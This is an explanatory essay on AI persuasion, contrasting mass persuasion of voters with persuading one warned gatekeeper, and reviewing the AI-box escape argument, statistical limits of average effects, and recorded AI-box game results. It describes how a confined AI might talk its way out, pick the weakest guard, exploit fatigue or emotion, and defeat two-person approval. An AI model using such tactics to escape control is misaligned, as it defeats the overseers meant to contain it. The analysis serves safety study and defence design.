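# Persuading one alert gatekeeper and persuading a public: what the evidence on AI persuasion measures

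## Two kinds of persuasion and the argument that a confined AI could talk its way out

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe or do, usually through conversation or written text. Much of the interest in it concerns elections, advertising and fraud, where a persuader reaches many people. Since at least the 1990s, writers on AI safety have worried instead that a powerful AI kept on an isolated computer might talk its guard into letting it out. The word "persuasive" means different things in the two discussions.

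In one hypothetical case, a chatbot talks with ten thousand voters about a ballot measure, and support for the measure ends up three percentage points higher among them than among similar voters who never used it. (A percentage point, or pp, is one unit on a scale from 0 to 100, so a move from 50 to 62 is 12 pp.) In another, a chatbot talks with a single security officer, whose signature would connect its computer to the internet. Her employer has told her that the system will try to get her signature, she has resolved to withhold it, and she knows the system and its risks well. The outcome is whether she signs. A chatbot could swing a close vote without persuading anyone like her, and one that failed to persuade her could still be very effective in a political campaign.

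### Terms

A persuader tries to change the mind or decision of another person, the target, through any form of communication, including good arguments. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses. A chatbot that shows the security officer a valid proof of its own safety persuades her without manipulating her, but one that forges the test results manipulates her. Her signature has the same consequences either way, so an argument about whether confinement holds has to cover both kinds of persuasion.

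Mass persuasion means shifting the opinions or behaviour of a large audience. The usual measure is the average effect, which is the mean outcome among people who met the persuader minus the mean outcome among comparable people who did not. In the ballot example, the average effect is 3 percentage points. Targeted persuasion means getting a particular person to make a particular decision, and is measured by whether that person makes it.

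A gatekeeper is a person whose consent an AI needs before it, or something it is trying to obtain, can get past a barrier. Examples include the security officer, a volunteer who decides which code enters a software project, and a bank clerk who approves transfers. Some gatekeepers should be much harder to persuade than others, especially the alert gatekeeper, who has been warned to expect persuasion, wants to refuse, and is an expert in the subject.

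Forewarning should matter because a person who expects a persuasion attempt can discount friendliness, ask what the speaker stands to gain, and settle on a rule beforehand, such as never approving anything on the day it is requested. But warnings vary in quality. An employee who took a course on fraudulent email last spring has received a general warning, which is much less useful than knowing that this afternoon's conversation is an attempt. She may also have no particular wish to refuse and no way to check what she hears.

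Motivation affects whether a target uses her defences, because checking a claim takes effort, and so does saying no to someone polite for two hours. When interpreting an experiment, it matters whether participants are motivated to refuse or to be right, since the two motives call for different responses to a good argument. Someone paid for correct answers should change her mind when she hears a sound reason, whereas a guard ordered to keep a door shut should keep it shut and report the reason to her superiors. A target can also be motivated but lack other defences. A pensioner who badly wants to keep his savings may have had no warning and may not know how banks contact their customers.

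Expertise lets a target test a claim instead of taking it on trust. It is specific to a subject, so a chemist who guards a computer network is a layman there. How much expertise helps also depends on the job. A gatekeeper who only has to refuse needs very little knowledge, but one who has to judge whether a release would be safe needs a great deal, and may not have enough if the system knows more than she does. Expertise may even make a target easier to persuade with technical arguments, since they can only move someone able to follow them. An engineer who knows a system thoroughly but has no warning and no stake in the outcome is an expert but not an alert gatekeeper.

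### The escape argument

The escape argument holds that confinement fails because a sufficiently capable AI could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. It has four premises:

1. The AI can communicate with a gatekeeper.
2. The gatekeeper can release it.
3. Some message or conversation would make this gatekeeper do so.
4. The AI can find that message or conversation.

If all four are true, and the AI is trying to get out, it gets out.

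Premises 1 and 2 describe the set-up. Anyone can check them by inspecting the wiring and the rules, and designers can weaken them, for example by limiting the AI's answers to yes or no or by requiring two signatures. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about an individual. Write *p(g, m)* for the probability that gatekeeper *g* releases the AI after conversation *m*. Premise 3 is true of *g* if *p(g, m)* is high for at least one *m*. Premise 4 is true if the AI can learn enough about *g* to pick such an *m* in the conversations it gets. An average effect, by contrast, is the mean result of the conversations a persuader actually held with many people.

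Premise 3 can seem trivial or extravagant, depending on the gatekeeper's instructions. Most confinement plans include a condition for release, because people build expensive machines to use them. If the officer's orders are to connect the computer once she is satisfied that it is safe, then by design some conversation would lead her to connect it, and the remaining question is whether the AI can imitate that conversation convincingly. If her orders are never to connect it, premise 3 requires that something could make her break them, which is a much stronger claim and the one that needs evidence.

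The gap between premises 3 and 4 is easy to miss. In online discussions of the argument, people have pictured the conversation as a game tree, in which the AI works out every reply the gatekeeper might make and every answer to it. Even a perfect map of the tree would not help the AI if no branch ends in release. An AI could predict a stubborn person's replies without being able to change her decision, and great intelligence guarantees that second ability only if premise 3 is already true of her. Conversely, there may be a sentence that would persuade the officer, perhaps about something known only to her family, but the AI may have no way to discover it.

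### Where the argument came from

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement is impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could surely give "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The keepers in this example are willing to act on the prisoner's advice and never have to decide whether to release him, so the argument does not depend on anyone breaking a resolution to keep him confined.

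*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents the version of the argument with a resolute gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, posted it to a mailing list in July 2002. In the opening dialogue, one speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one that thinks both faster and better than a human, would simply convince them, because "Humans are not secure." The first speaker then insists that he can always just say no, which changes his position from releasing the AI under a condition to never releasing it. The second answers that the AI would make him want to let it out, a reply meant to defeat both positions. The second speaker's general claim is that such a mind can "probably" take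 over a human one through a text-only terminal. The exchange ends with a challenge to settle the matter through the AI-box game, in which one person plays the confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Yudkowsky had played it twice by the time he posted the message.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a suggested protocol that describes the gatekeeper exactly. He set out two claims in dispute and called each of them very strong. One is his own, about what a transhuman can do to a human mind. The other belongs to the sceptic, who says he cannot imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade him once his mind is made up. Both claims can be true, since a person may fail to imagine a message that exists, and together they specify whom the AI must persuade. The gatekeeper knows what the AI is after and may resolve to believe anything, as firmly and as far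 in advance as he likes. By default he plays someone intimately familiar with the AI project. He is therefore forewarned, expert and motivated, at least in the sense of having made up his mind, so these rules already include nearly everything in the definition of an alert gatekeeper.

The protocol also deliberately excludes two situations by giving the gatekeeper sole power to release the AI, along with the social right to do so. Yudkowsky conceded that where security is lax, a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but he treated that as a different question. He also set aside committees, listing them only as a variant that others might try. These exclusions make the protocol a cleaner test of premises 3 and 4 but less like real institutions, where staff such as janitors have phones and important decisions often need several people.

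In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which advanced AI would be developed inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak out. He thought this ideal was unattainable, or at least pointless, because merely observing the AI lets information out, and an AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them. He distinguished two levels of ability an AI might have when dealing with human keepers. An AI somewhat more intelligent than people could presumably find many things to say that would win it access to the outside world, such as describing the diseases it would cure or the people who will die in the coming days if it stays confined. He thought the task would be straightforward for an AI far beyond human intelligence, since it could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out which communications lead to access. He added that it might not even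 need a conversation, because with access to human texts it could model its observers and behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

This is the fullest early defence of premise 4, and its weak point is the step from human psychology in general to the person on duty. A model of how people usually respond makes an AI good at persuading people who respond that way. Chalmers gave no separate reason why it should work on someone selected and trained to respond differently, and he cited Yudkowsky's games in a footnote as evidence. He thought, however, that with the weaker systems of the early stages of AI, people who avoid communicating with the system could reasonably expect at least an initial period of observing it without giving up control.

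In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's paper *Thinking inside the box* examined a narrower design, an "oracle" AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges even there. An oracle that keeps to this design has no robot arm or network connection, so it can affect the world only through a person who reads an answer and acts on it. That reader is therefore the main barrier to escape, but the oracle is worth having only if the reader sometimes follows its recommendations.

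Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. Reason's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, quotes a line from the book's chapter on control, that human beings "are not secure systems", least of all against a superintelligent schemer. Bostrom identified the gatekeepers as the programmers during development and the owner once the system is in use. The two are not equally alert, since an owner may know far less about the system than its programmers do. Bostrom thought a text-only channel would make manipulation slightly harder, and he considered a human gatekeeper an auxiliary precaution that guarantees nothing. A summary of the chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies likewise noted that an AI limited to answering yes or no might find it difficult to trick a gatekeeper.

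An earlier chapter of the book lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, an AI could use this power to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it wants. The category therefore includes both persuading the security officer and persuading the ten thousand voters. Bostrom also defined a superpower as excelling sufficiently at such a task, and held that a full superintelligence would excel at all six. This makes it nearly true by definition that a superintelligence could talk its way past a guard. That is a legitimate premise for a book about what follows if such a system exists, but it doesn't help us judge how close any actual system is to doing this. It also gives no reason to expect that skill at persuading large audiences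 and skill at persuading one resolute guard grow at the same rate.

### What to ask of a case

Apart from the games, these writers based their argument on the size of the gap between human and machine intelligence. Evidence about real systems and real people has to come from other sources, and how relevant each piece is to the escape argument depends on a few details.

Who was the target? It may have been a sample of the public, someone in a position of responsibility, or someone the persuader chose as likely to give in. Was the target warned, motivated and expert? These are three separate questions, and for motivation it also matters whether the target wanted to refuse or wanted to be right.

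Persuasion can be judged by different measures of success. A shift on an opinion scale has no consequences for the target, and she can reverse it the next day. A signature or a bank transfer usually does have consequences and is harder to reverse. Under Yudkowsky's strict standard, an AI player did not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. A real AI would not be bound by these rules, so a case that fails his standard can still describe a way out.

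The last question is how many attempts the persuader had. Premise 4 is a claim about search, and a search is more likely to succeed with more attempts. An AI that gets one conversation with one officer has to find the right words in that conversation. If it can come back every day, or try forty officers when any one of them can sign, it only has to succeed once.

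## Why an average effect does not show whether one person will give way

Suppose the chatbot that talked with ten thousand voters raised support for the ballot measure by 3 percentage points. That result doesn't show which voters changed their minds because of the chatbot, or whether it would have changed the security officer's mind if she had taken part.

Each voter has two possible outcomes, the vote she casts after the conversation and the vote she would have cast without it. The effect of the conversation on her is the difference between the two, and only one of them ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His statistical way round it was to give up on the individual and estimate the average. Write *Y*(1) for a person's outcome with the conversation, *Y*(0) for her outcome without it, and *E* for the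 mean over everyone. Then

*E*[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] = *E*[*Y*(1)] − *E*[*Y*(0)].

An experimenter can estimate the two terms on the right from different people, as long as they assign the conversation at random. A randomised experiment can therefore estimate the left-hand side, which is the average effect, without anyone observing any of the individual differences it averages.

This works because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. No such rule holds for the share of people who moved more than 50 points, or for the largest move in the group, and these matter more to someone choosing a gatekeeper. Medical researchers have the same difficulty estimating the probability that a patient benefits from a treatment. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly misunderstand this point, and that even a randomised trial cannot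 reveal the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions.

### One average, many populations

A mean shift of 12 percentage points arises if everyone moves 12 points, but also if 15% of people move 80 points and the rest stay put (0.15 × 80 = 12), or if half the group moves 40 points towards the persuader and the other half moves 16 points away. The persuader gets a large change from nobody in the first case and from about one person in seven in the second. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Inequality in treatment benefits*, made this criticism of medical trials, many of which report an average without addressing whether the treatment helps many people or few. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) points out that a few extreme cases can also pull an average away from what happened to most people.

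An average effect can limit how many people moved a long way, but it does not show how many did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) estimated a mean shift of 13.9 percentage points for AI systems arguing about British policy. If nobody moved backwards, at most about 28% of people (13.9 / 50) can have moved 50 points or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 13.9. It is also possible that nobody moved that far, since everyone might have moved exactly 13.9 points.

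The 28% ceiling holds only if nobody moved backwards. If some people did, more of the others could have moved a long way. In the extreme case, where everyone starts at 50 and ends at either 0 or 100, a mean shift of 13.9 requires about 64% to move all the way up and 36% all the way down. That split is far-fetched for a policy survey, but a gatekeeper who has been told to expect manipulation is quite likely to move backwards to some degree, since she may trust the system less after a polished appeal than before it.

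Two persuaders with nearly equal average effects can differ considerably in how often they produce large changes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about. A version of the language model GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed then argued for or against the theory. Among 1,092 participants, arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference in size that could easily be chance. But 16% of those who heard the case against moved 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for, so arguing against worked more than twice as often when a change that large was needed.

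Costello and colleagues could count individual changes because they questioned each person before and after the conversation and used the earlier answer as an estimate of what that person would have said without it. This is the other way to get around the Fundamental Problem, and Holland called it the scientific solution. It assumes that the person's answer would otherwise have stayed the same, just as someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on assumes that the lamp would otherwise have stayed off. Earlier experiments of the same design support this assumption for averages, since people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic barely changed their beliefs. The assumption is less secure for individuals, whose ratings can rise and fall while the group's average stays the same.

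Wandering is unlikely to explain the largest changes. In a follow-up with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 in a single conversation, then fell to 10 after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. So one person's belief can change greatly, at least if that person starts out undecided and has no reason to resist.

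### What the full results can add

An experimenter usually has the individual answers from people who had the conversation and from people who did not, as well as the two averages. She cannot tell which answer in one group belongs with which answer in the other. Every way of pairing them gives a possible set of individual effects, and the most extreme pairings give the limits on what those effects could be. Kaji and Cao (2023), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, derived limits of this kind for subgroups, such as people who would have scored low without the treatment. They proved that the limits are sharp, meaning that some pairing reaches each one, so the data alone cannot narrow them further.

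If 50% of a group would consent to a request without the conversation and 62% would consent with it, then the conversation must have caused at least 12% of the group to consent. The share could be as high as 50%, if everyone who would have refused gave way and 38% of the group refused a request they would otherwise have granted.

Economists often remove this range by assuming that nobody turns against the request. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, call this assumption "no backlash" and show that it divides a population into three types. In the example, 50% are already persuaded, 12% are persuadable and 38% are never persuadable, at least by this conversation. A randomised experiment can estimate those shares, but Jun and Lee point out that it cannot identify any one person's type. It therefore cannot show whether the officer is among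 the 38%.

Without such assumptions, the limits can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a field experiment on requiring pawnshop borrowers to repay on a fixed schedule. The rule could raise costs for anywhere from a few percent of borrowers to about 72%. If the rule leaves borrowers' cost ranking unchanged, so that whoever had the tenth-highest cost without it also has the tenth-highest with it, the same data imply that around 90% benefit. Most of that precision comes from the ranking assumption, which the experiment could not check.

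Statisticians are still refining the limits. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) corrected a formula that Fan and Park published in 2010. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) showed that a finite group of participants can also reach the limits, whereas earlier proofs had assumed an infinite one. Better formulas describe the spread of effects in the group more accurately, but they do not show where a particular person falls within it.

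### Starting point and threshold

A person either consents or refuses, so whether a given amount of persuasion succeeds depends on how close she already was to consenting. If readiness to sign runs from 0 to 100 and a person signs once she reaches 90, a conversation that adds 12 points will get a signature from someone who started at 80 but not from someone who started at 10.

Real decisions also involve some luck, so it helps to think in odds, which are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. A 50% chance has odds of 1, and a 62% chance has odds of 0.62 / 0.38, or 1.63. Moving from 50% to 62% therefore multiplies the odds by 1.63, which is the same as adding 0.49 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. In a common statistical model of choice, a push of fixed strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds wherever the person starts. Its effect on her probability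 of saying yes is then very uneven:

| Chance of consent before | Chance after the same push | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.6% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 5% | 7.9% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.06 |

A gatekeeper with a 1% chance of consenting has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 1.63 raises her chance only to about 1.6%. It would take more than nine effects of that size, compounded, to raise it to 50%.

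These figures are illustrative and do not predict what real gatekeepers will do. Attitude scales do not measure probabilities, so a person who rates her agreement at 62 out of 100 does not have a 62% chance of acting on it. The multiplier could also be smaller for a target who has been warned, or larger for one whose worries the persuader knows in detail.

Expressing the same effect as a persuasion rate gives a very different answer. The persuasion rate is the share of people who act because of a message among those who would not have acted without it. Jun and Lee (2018) showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that, if there is no backlash, this rate equals the average effect divided by the share of people who would not have acted without the message. A rise from 50% to 62% gives a persuasion rate of 12 / 50, or 24%. If that rate applied to gatekeepers with a 1% chance of consenting,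 their chance would rise to nearly 25%, about fifteen times the figure calculated from the odds.

Log-odds seem better for estimating how persuasion would affect a resolute guard, because many of the people who refuse in an evenly split group were close to agreeing, and a guard with orders is not. But this is a judgement about guards that no experiment on undecided people can confirm. Jun and Lee also re-examined earlier persuasion studies and found that the effects varied widely, which is a reason to distrust any multiplier borrowed from elsewhere.

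Some evidence on real actions fits the threshold picture. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who did, presumably because supporters were already closer to signing. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in another. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, and the split between supporters and others came from an exploratory analysis. Still, the results give little reason to think that an AI which improves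 an opponent's opinion of a cause has moved her equally far towards acting on it.

### Repeated attempts

If a gatekeeper has a 1.6% chance of consenting to each of fifty independent attempts, the chance that she consents at least once is about 56%. Most of that comes from the number of attempts. If persuasion had added nothing and the chance per attempt had stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one success would still have been about 40%.

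Attempts on the same person are not independent, however. One of Holland's stability assumptions, which he called causal transience, is that earlier exposure does not change how something responds later. This assumption, though reasonable for a lamp, is a poor one for a guard, who remembers what the system told her yesterday. If growing wariness halves the chance of success after every refusal, the chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts is only about 3%. If fatigue instead makes each attempt 1.05 times as likely to succeed as the one before, that chance is about 97%. The persuader may also learn from each refusal which objections it has to answer.

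Even if nobody grows wary or tired, a success rate of 1.6% might mean either that every gatekeeper has a 1.6% chance of giving way in each conversation, or that 1.6% of gatekeepers always give way and the rest never do. In the second case, fifty attempts on one gatekeeper are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt, while one attempt on each of fifty gatekeepers picked at random still has about a 56% chance of at least one success. The two cases cannot be distinguished in an experiment with one conversation per person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

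### Choosing the weakest gatekeeper

If any one of several people can release the AI, security depends mainly on the weakest of them. Suppose forty officers can each connect the computer to the internet. Thirty-nine have a 0.1% chance of giving way, and one, who is new and unhappy in the job, has a 20% chance. The average is 0.6%, which is how often a persuader succeeds if it picks an officer at random. A persuader that can identify the new officer succeeds 20% of the time. One that knows nothing about the officers but tries each of them once succeeds about 23% of the time, if they decide independently.

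Trying everyone is risky for the persuader, because an officer who refuses can report the attempt and put the other thirty-nine on guard. Going straight to the weakest officer avoids most of that risk, but the persuader has to know who she is. Whoever designs the defences also needs to know this. In this example, training that halves the risk for each of the thirty-nine strong officers lowers the overall risk only from 23% to about 21.5%, while halving it for the new officer alone lowers the overall risk to about 13%.

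### Requiring two approvals

Requiring two people to approve a release reverses the advantage, because the persuader has to succeed twice. If each person has a 1.62% chance of giving way and they judge independently, the chance that both do is 0.0162 × 0.0162, or about 0.026% per attempt. The chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts on the pair succeeds is about 1.3%.

If the two officers always fail together, the chance that both approve stays at 1.6%. This could happen if both rely on the same forged test report, or if the second officer signs because she sees that the first has signed. The persuader might also win over one officer and let her persuade her colleague, who is probably less wary of her than of the machine. If the correlation between their decisions is only 0.1, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always decide alike, the chance that both approve is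 still about 0.19%, seven times the figure for independent judges. The rule therefore protects best when the two officers check different evidence and neither knows what the other has decided.

A small average effect does not prove safety, because a few people may be very easy to persuade and a persuader may have time to find them. A large average effect can come entirely from people who were already close to agreeing, so it does not prove danger. Researchers can measure directly how often alert gatekeepers give way by having a persuader try to convince some of them and counting how many do, but measuring a rate near 1% would require a great many gatekeepers.

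## The AI-box games: people playing the AI against a warned gatekeeper

The AI-box game is an informal, direct test of whether a warned gatekeeper will give way to an AI played by a person. Yudkowsky won the first two games in 2002. A few enthusiasts have played it since, most of them members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI.

### The rules

The players talk by private text chat for at least two hours. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the AI player may lie and ignore the usual ethics of persuasion, but may not use real-world rewards or threats, such as a promise to pay the gatekeeper afterwards. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. The gatekeeper may resist with good logic, bad logic or plain refusal, and may drop out of character, but he has to keep talking until the minimum time is up and cannot destroy the AI for asking to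 leave. He has no committee or friends to consult. If he asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. A gatekeeper who asks to inspect the AI's source code sees whatever the AI player says he sees, on the assumption that a real transhuman AI could disguise its code. The gatekeeper's supposed familiarity with the project therefore gives him no independent facts. This makes the game a much better test of whether warning and resolve protect a gatekeeper than of whether expertise does.

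The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. Secrecy and the two-hour minimum were the only rules agreed for the first two games, and Yudkowsky wrote the rest afterwards. He says he voluntarily followed the AI's side of the protocol in both games.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, said that the point of the game was to refute people who could not imagine even a transhuman AI persuading them against their will, so his policy was to play only against people who held that view and also advocated confinement.

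One release is enough to refute a gatekeeper who says nobody could persuade him to let the AI out. If a person managed it, a more capable AI presumably could too. A failed attempt proves much less, because the person playing the AI may not have been good enough. Estimating how often gatekeepers give way would require counting the failures as carefully as the successes.

### The results

Yudkowsky's first gatekeeper lost $10 by releasing him, and his second lost $20. The second knew how the first game had ended and was still sure that nothing could persuade him. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three more games, which he played after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first of the three games and lost the next two. He stopped because he did not like the person he became when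 he started to lose. His original condition was that gatekeepers sincerely believe no AI could persuade them, but these gatekeepers had struck him as curious rather than convinced.

The other frequent AI player, a LessWrong member who writes as Tuxedage, lost a game in January 2013. His post that September, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. To find out whether he had won by skill or luck, Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bids for further games and lost both. Those gatekeepers agreed to pay $300 to play, or $750 if they released him. He later put his record at three wins and three losses. That tally may include his win as gatekeeper, so he won either two or three games as the AI.

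There are three other accounts of these games. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) described a win and published the log. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch (2024) described releasing a housemate called Ra. In *Gatekeeper Victory*, Double explained how an attempt as the AI failed.

| AI player and gatekeeper | Date | Stake | Result | Transcript |
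|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released | Secret |
| Yudkowsky, David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released | Secret |
| Yudkowsky, third game | 2002–2008 | Up to thousands of dollars to the AI player for getting out | Released | Secret |
| Yudkowsky, fourth and fifth games | 2002–2008 | As in the third game | Refused twice | Secret |
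| Tuxedage, first game | January 2013 | Unclear | Refused | Secret |
| Tuxedage, SoundLogic | September 2013 | Unclear | Released | Secret, but an outsider read it |
| Tuxedage, Alexei and an anonymous gatekeeper | September 2013 | $300 to play, $750 if released | Refused twice | Secret, but Alexei read the other log |
| Tuxedage, one or two later games | Late 2013 | Unclear | Released | Secret |
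| pinkgothic, Tarwedge | 2015 | None | Released | Published, partly rebuilt from memory |
| Double, DaemonicSigil | After 2015 | None | Refused | Extracts published |
| Ra, datawitch | 2024 | None | Released | Secret |

The rules also varied. Yudkowsky's version lets a gatekeeper answer every message with a single letter or browse the web during the game. Tuxedage banned both, which he thought helped the AI player slightly. Double and pinkgothic used Tuxedage's rules.

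### What the players say decided it

Yudkowsky has said very little about how he won, beyond denying that he bribed anyone or had a clever trick. "I just did it the hard way," he wrote. Others have said more, mostly crediting preparation and emotion rather than an unanswerable argument.

Tuxedage wrote his arguments beforehand, fitted them to the gatekeeper's personality and tried to immerse the gatekeeper in the story until it began to feel real. He thought good fiction writers would be much better at this. He accepted that a particular person might have a trigger that is hard to find, but he did not believe that any one trigger works on everyone.

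Tuxedage's losses show how easily this approach can fail. He had met Alexei before and still misread him. They had changed the rules so that Alexei, not the AI player, decided what was true in the imagined world, and Alexei believed he would have lost without that change. The anonymous gatekeeper deliberately misled Tuxedage for much of a five-hour game. This gatekeeper had also read Tuxedage's earlier posts and thought there was a large chance he would have given in without them. If he was right, reading about past attempts is useful training for a gatekeeper.

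pinkgothic won with a moral appeal. The character was a friendly AI that suffered in isolation and feared that its keepers might already have erased its memory and started it again. Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, spent most of the game asking questions to use up the time. He said afterwards that his slip had been to engage with the subject of release at all. By pinkgothic's account he ended up confused, unable to find his way back to his reasons for refusing.

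He let the AI out after two hours and 32 minutes. At the start pinkgothic had told him that the AI would lose at two hours and 30 minutes, but he had not checked the clock. datawitch also let the AI out after the two-hour limit, in a game that took about four hours. The protocol allows a game to run over as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking, but both gatekeepers could have won by leaving on time. Alexei had a fixed appointment afterwards and had to leave when his time was up. Tuxedage suspected that he would have won if Alexei had stayed, so the appointment may have protected Alexei better than resolve protected the other two.

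datawitch had planned to rely on stubbornness, if necessary by admitting that the AI was right and refusing anyway. It did not work, and datawitch compared the experience to running a "social marathon". Asked whether the same approach would succeed a second time, datawitch said that it would, and faster.

SoundLogic, by contrast, was unsure shortly after the game whether releasing Tuxedage had been right, and after more thought decided that it had not. SoundLogic described the change of mind as a phase, longer than a momentary lapse. That is long enough for an AI to escape if the gatekeeper can release it at once, but a rule requiring him to confirm his decision a few days later might have prevented this release.

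### What a win can show

The releases count as evidence against anyone's claim that nobody could talk him into it. The gatekeepers knew what the other player wanted, most intended to refuse, and their opponents were human. Tarwedge had put his chance of losing at 0%. Alexei had put his at 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper at under 1%, and both held out but said they had come close to giving way. As Yudkowsky points out in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, failing to think of a convincing argument does not show that none exists. For the gatekeepers who lost, some conversation led to release, as the escape argument requires, at least within a game.

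Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his protocol page. The gatekeeper who released the AI in Yudkowsky's third game still supported confining AI systems afterward, where it makes sense.

Secrecy makes it hard to learn more from most of the games. Yudkowsky defended it by predicting that people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for that, and would then find it easier to believe they were immune. He has a point, since a good AI player would have tried a different approach on them. datawitch added that the players would have talked differently if they had expected anyone to read the log. But without a transcript, nobody can judge how hard the gatekeeper resisted, or whether he gave way for a reason that would not apply to a real guard. pinkgothic at first assumed that Yudkowsky would object to publication, but learned from him that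 he did not.

A commenter on datawitch's account suggested that a gatekeeper might only pretend to have released the AI, perhaps to make people take the danger seriously. When someone on the 2002 mailing list suggested that the AI player could cheat, Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules and announces any release himself. An AI player who got the gatekeeper to agree to a breach would already have shown some ability to persuade. This reply addresses cheating by the AI player, but not the possibility that both players agree on a story. Yudkowsky's expensive losses are better evidence that he did not stage his wins, because a player who could arrange the result would probably not have given up thousands of dollars. The commenter proposed that a trusted outsider read each log and publicly answer a few questions about it. Alexei did something close to this for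 the anonymous game when he confirmed that it had taken place and that the players had followed the rules.

Selective reporting could distort the record more than fraud. The table contains at least seven releases and six refusals, which makes the AI player look about as likely to win as to lose. Suppose people have played 100 games and the AI player won 10. If they wrote up every win but only one loss in nine, the published record would show ten wins and ten losses. Several commenters on datawitch's account mentioned games they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether people fail to report a result that seems so predictable. In 2013 Tuxedage said that AI wins were the exception among the many games he knew of.

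The protocol's remedy is to announce the game and the stake publicly beforehand. Double did so in *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested*, and later added the loss to the same post. datawitch told only a few friends. Yudkowsky's protocol page lists his first two games but not the later three, which include both of his losses, though he reported them in his essay.

Players also volunteer, and some are curious about what losing feels like. Hal Finney (2002), writing to the same mailing list, asked why the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in. He suggested that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game and give him reasons to refuse, so that everyone could see how committed he was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and said he would suggest it next time. He does not mention any such interview in his account of the later games.

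Ten dollars is a weak reason to hold out for two hours. The protocol offers an even bet as a tougher alternative, but Yudkowsky asked there why the AI player should need a larger handicap. His own results suggest a reason, since he won both games played for low stakes but only one of the three played for higher stakes. The gatekeeper who lost at higher stakes said later that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a serious reason outside the game to win.

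Five games are too few to show whether the stakes mattered. If they made no difference and three wins fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would be among the wins 30% of the time. Tuxedage also lost his two auctioned games, but Alexei's change to the rules and the other gatekeeper's preparation could explain those results just as well. One commenter on datawitch's account offered to play gatekeeper for at least $10,000 of his own money against $1,000 of the AI player's. He predicted that nobody would accept, although the bet would be worth taking for anyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance of getting out.

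Even when a large bet is at stake, the gatekeeper knows that releasing the AI will do no harm, and he may let it out because that seems the right ending to the story. Yudkowsky distinguished his experiment from role-play, in which both sides should have a fair chance of winning. He wrote that it would have been a fair answer if the AI's side had no chance. His rules also let the gatekeeper step outside the story whenever he likes. But a gatekeeper who is enjoying the story may not want to, and pinkgothic thought that Tarwedge's investment in his role had made doing so difficult for him. The fiction also puts the AI player at a disadvantage, because a real AI might hand over a cure for a disease, while the player can only say that there is one.

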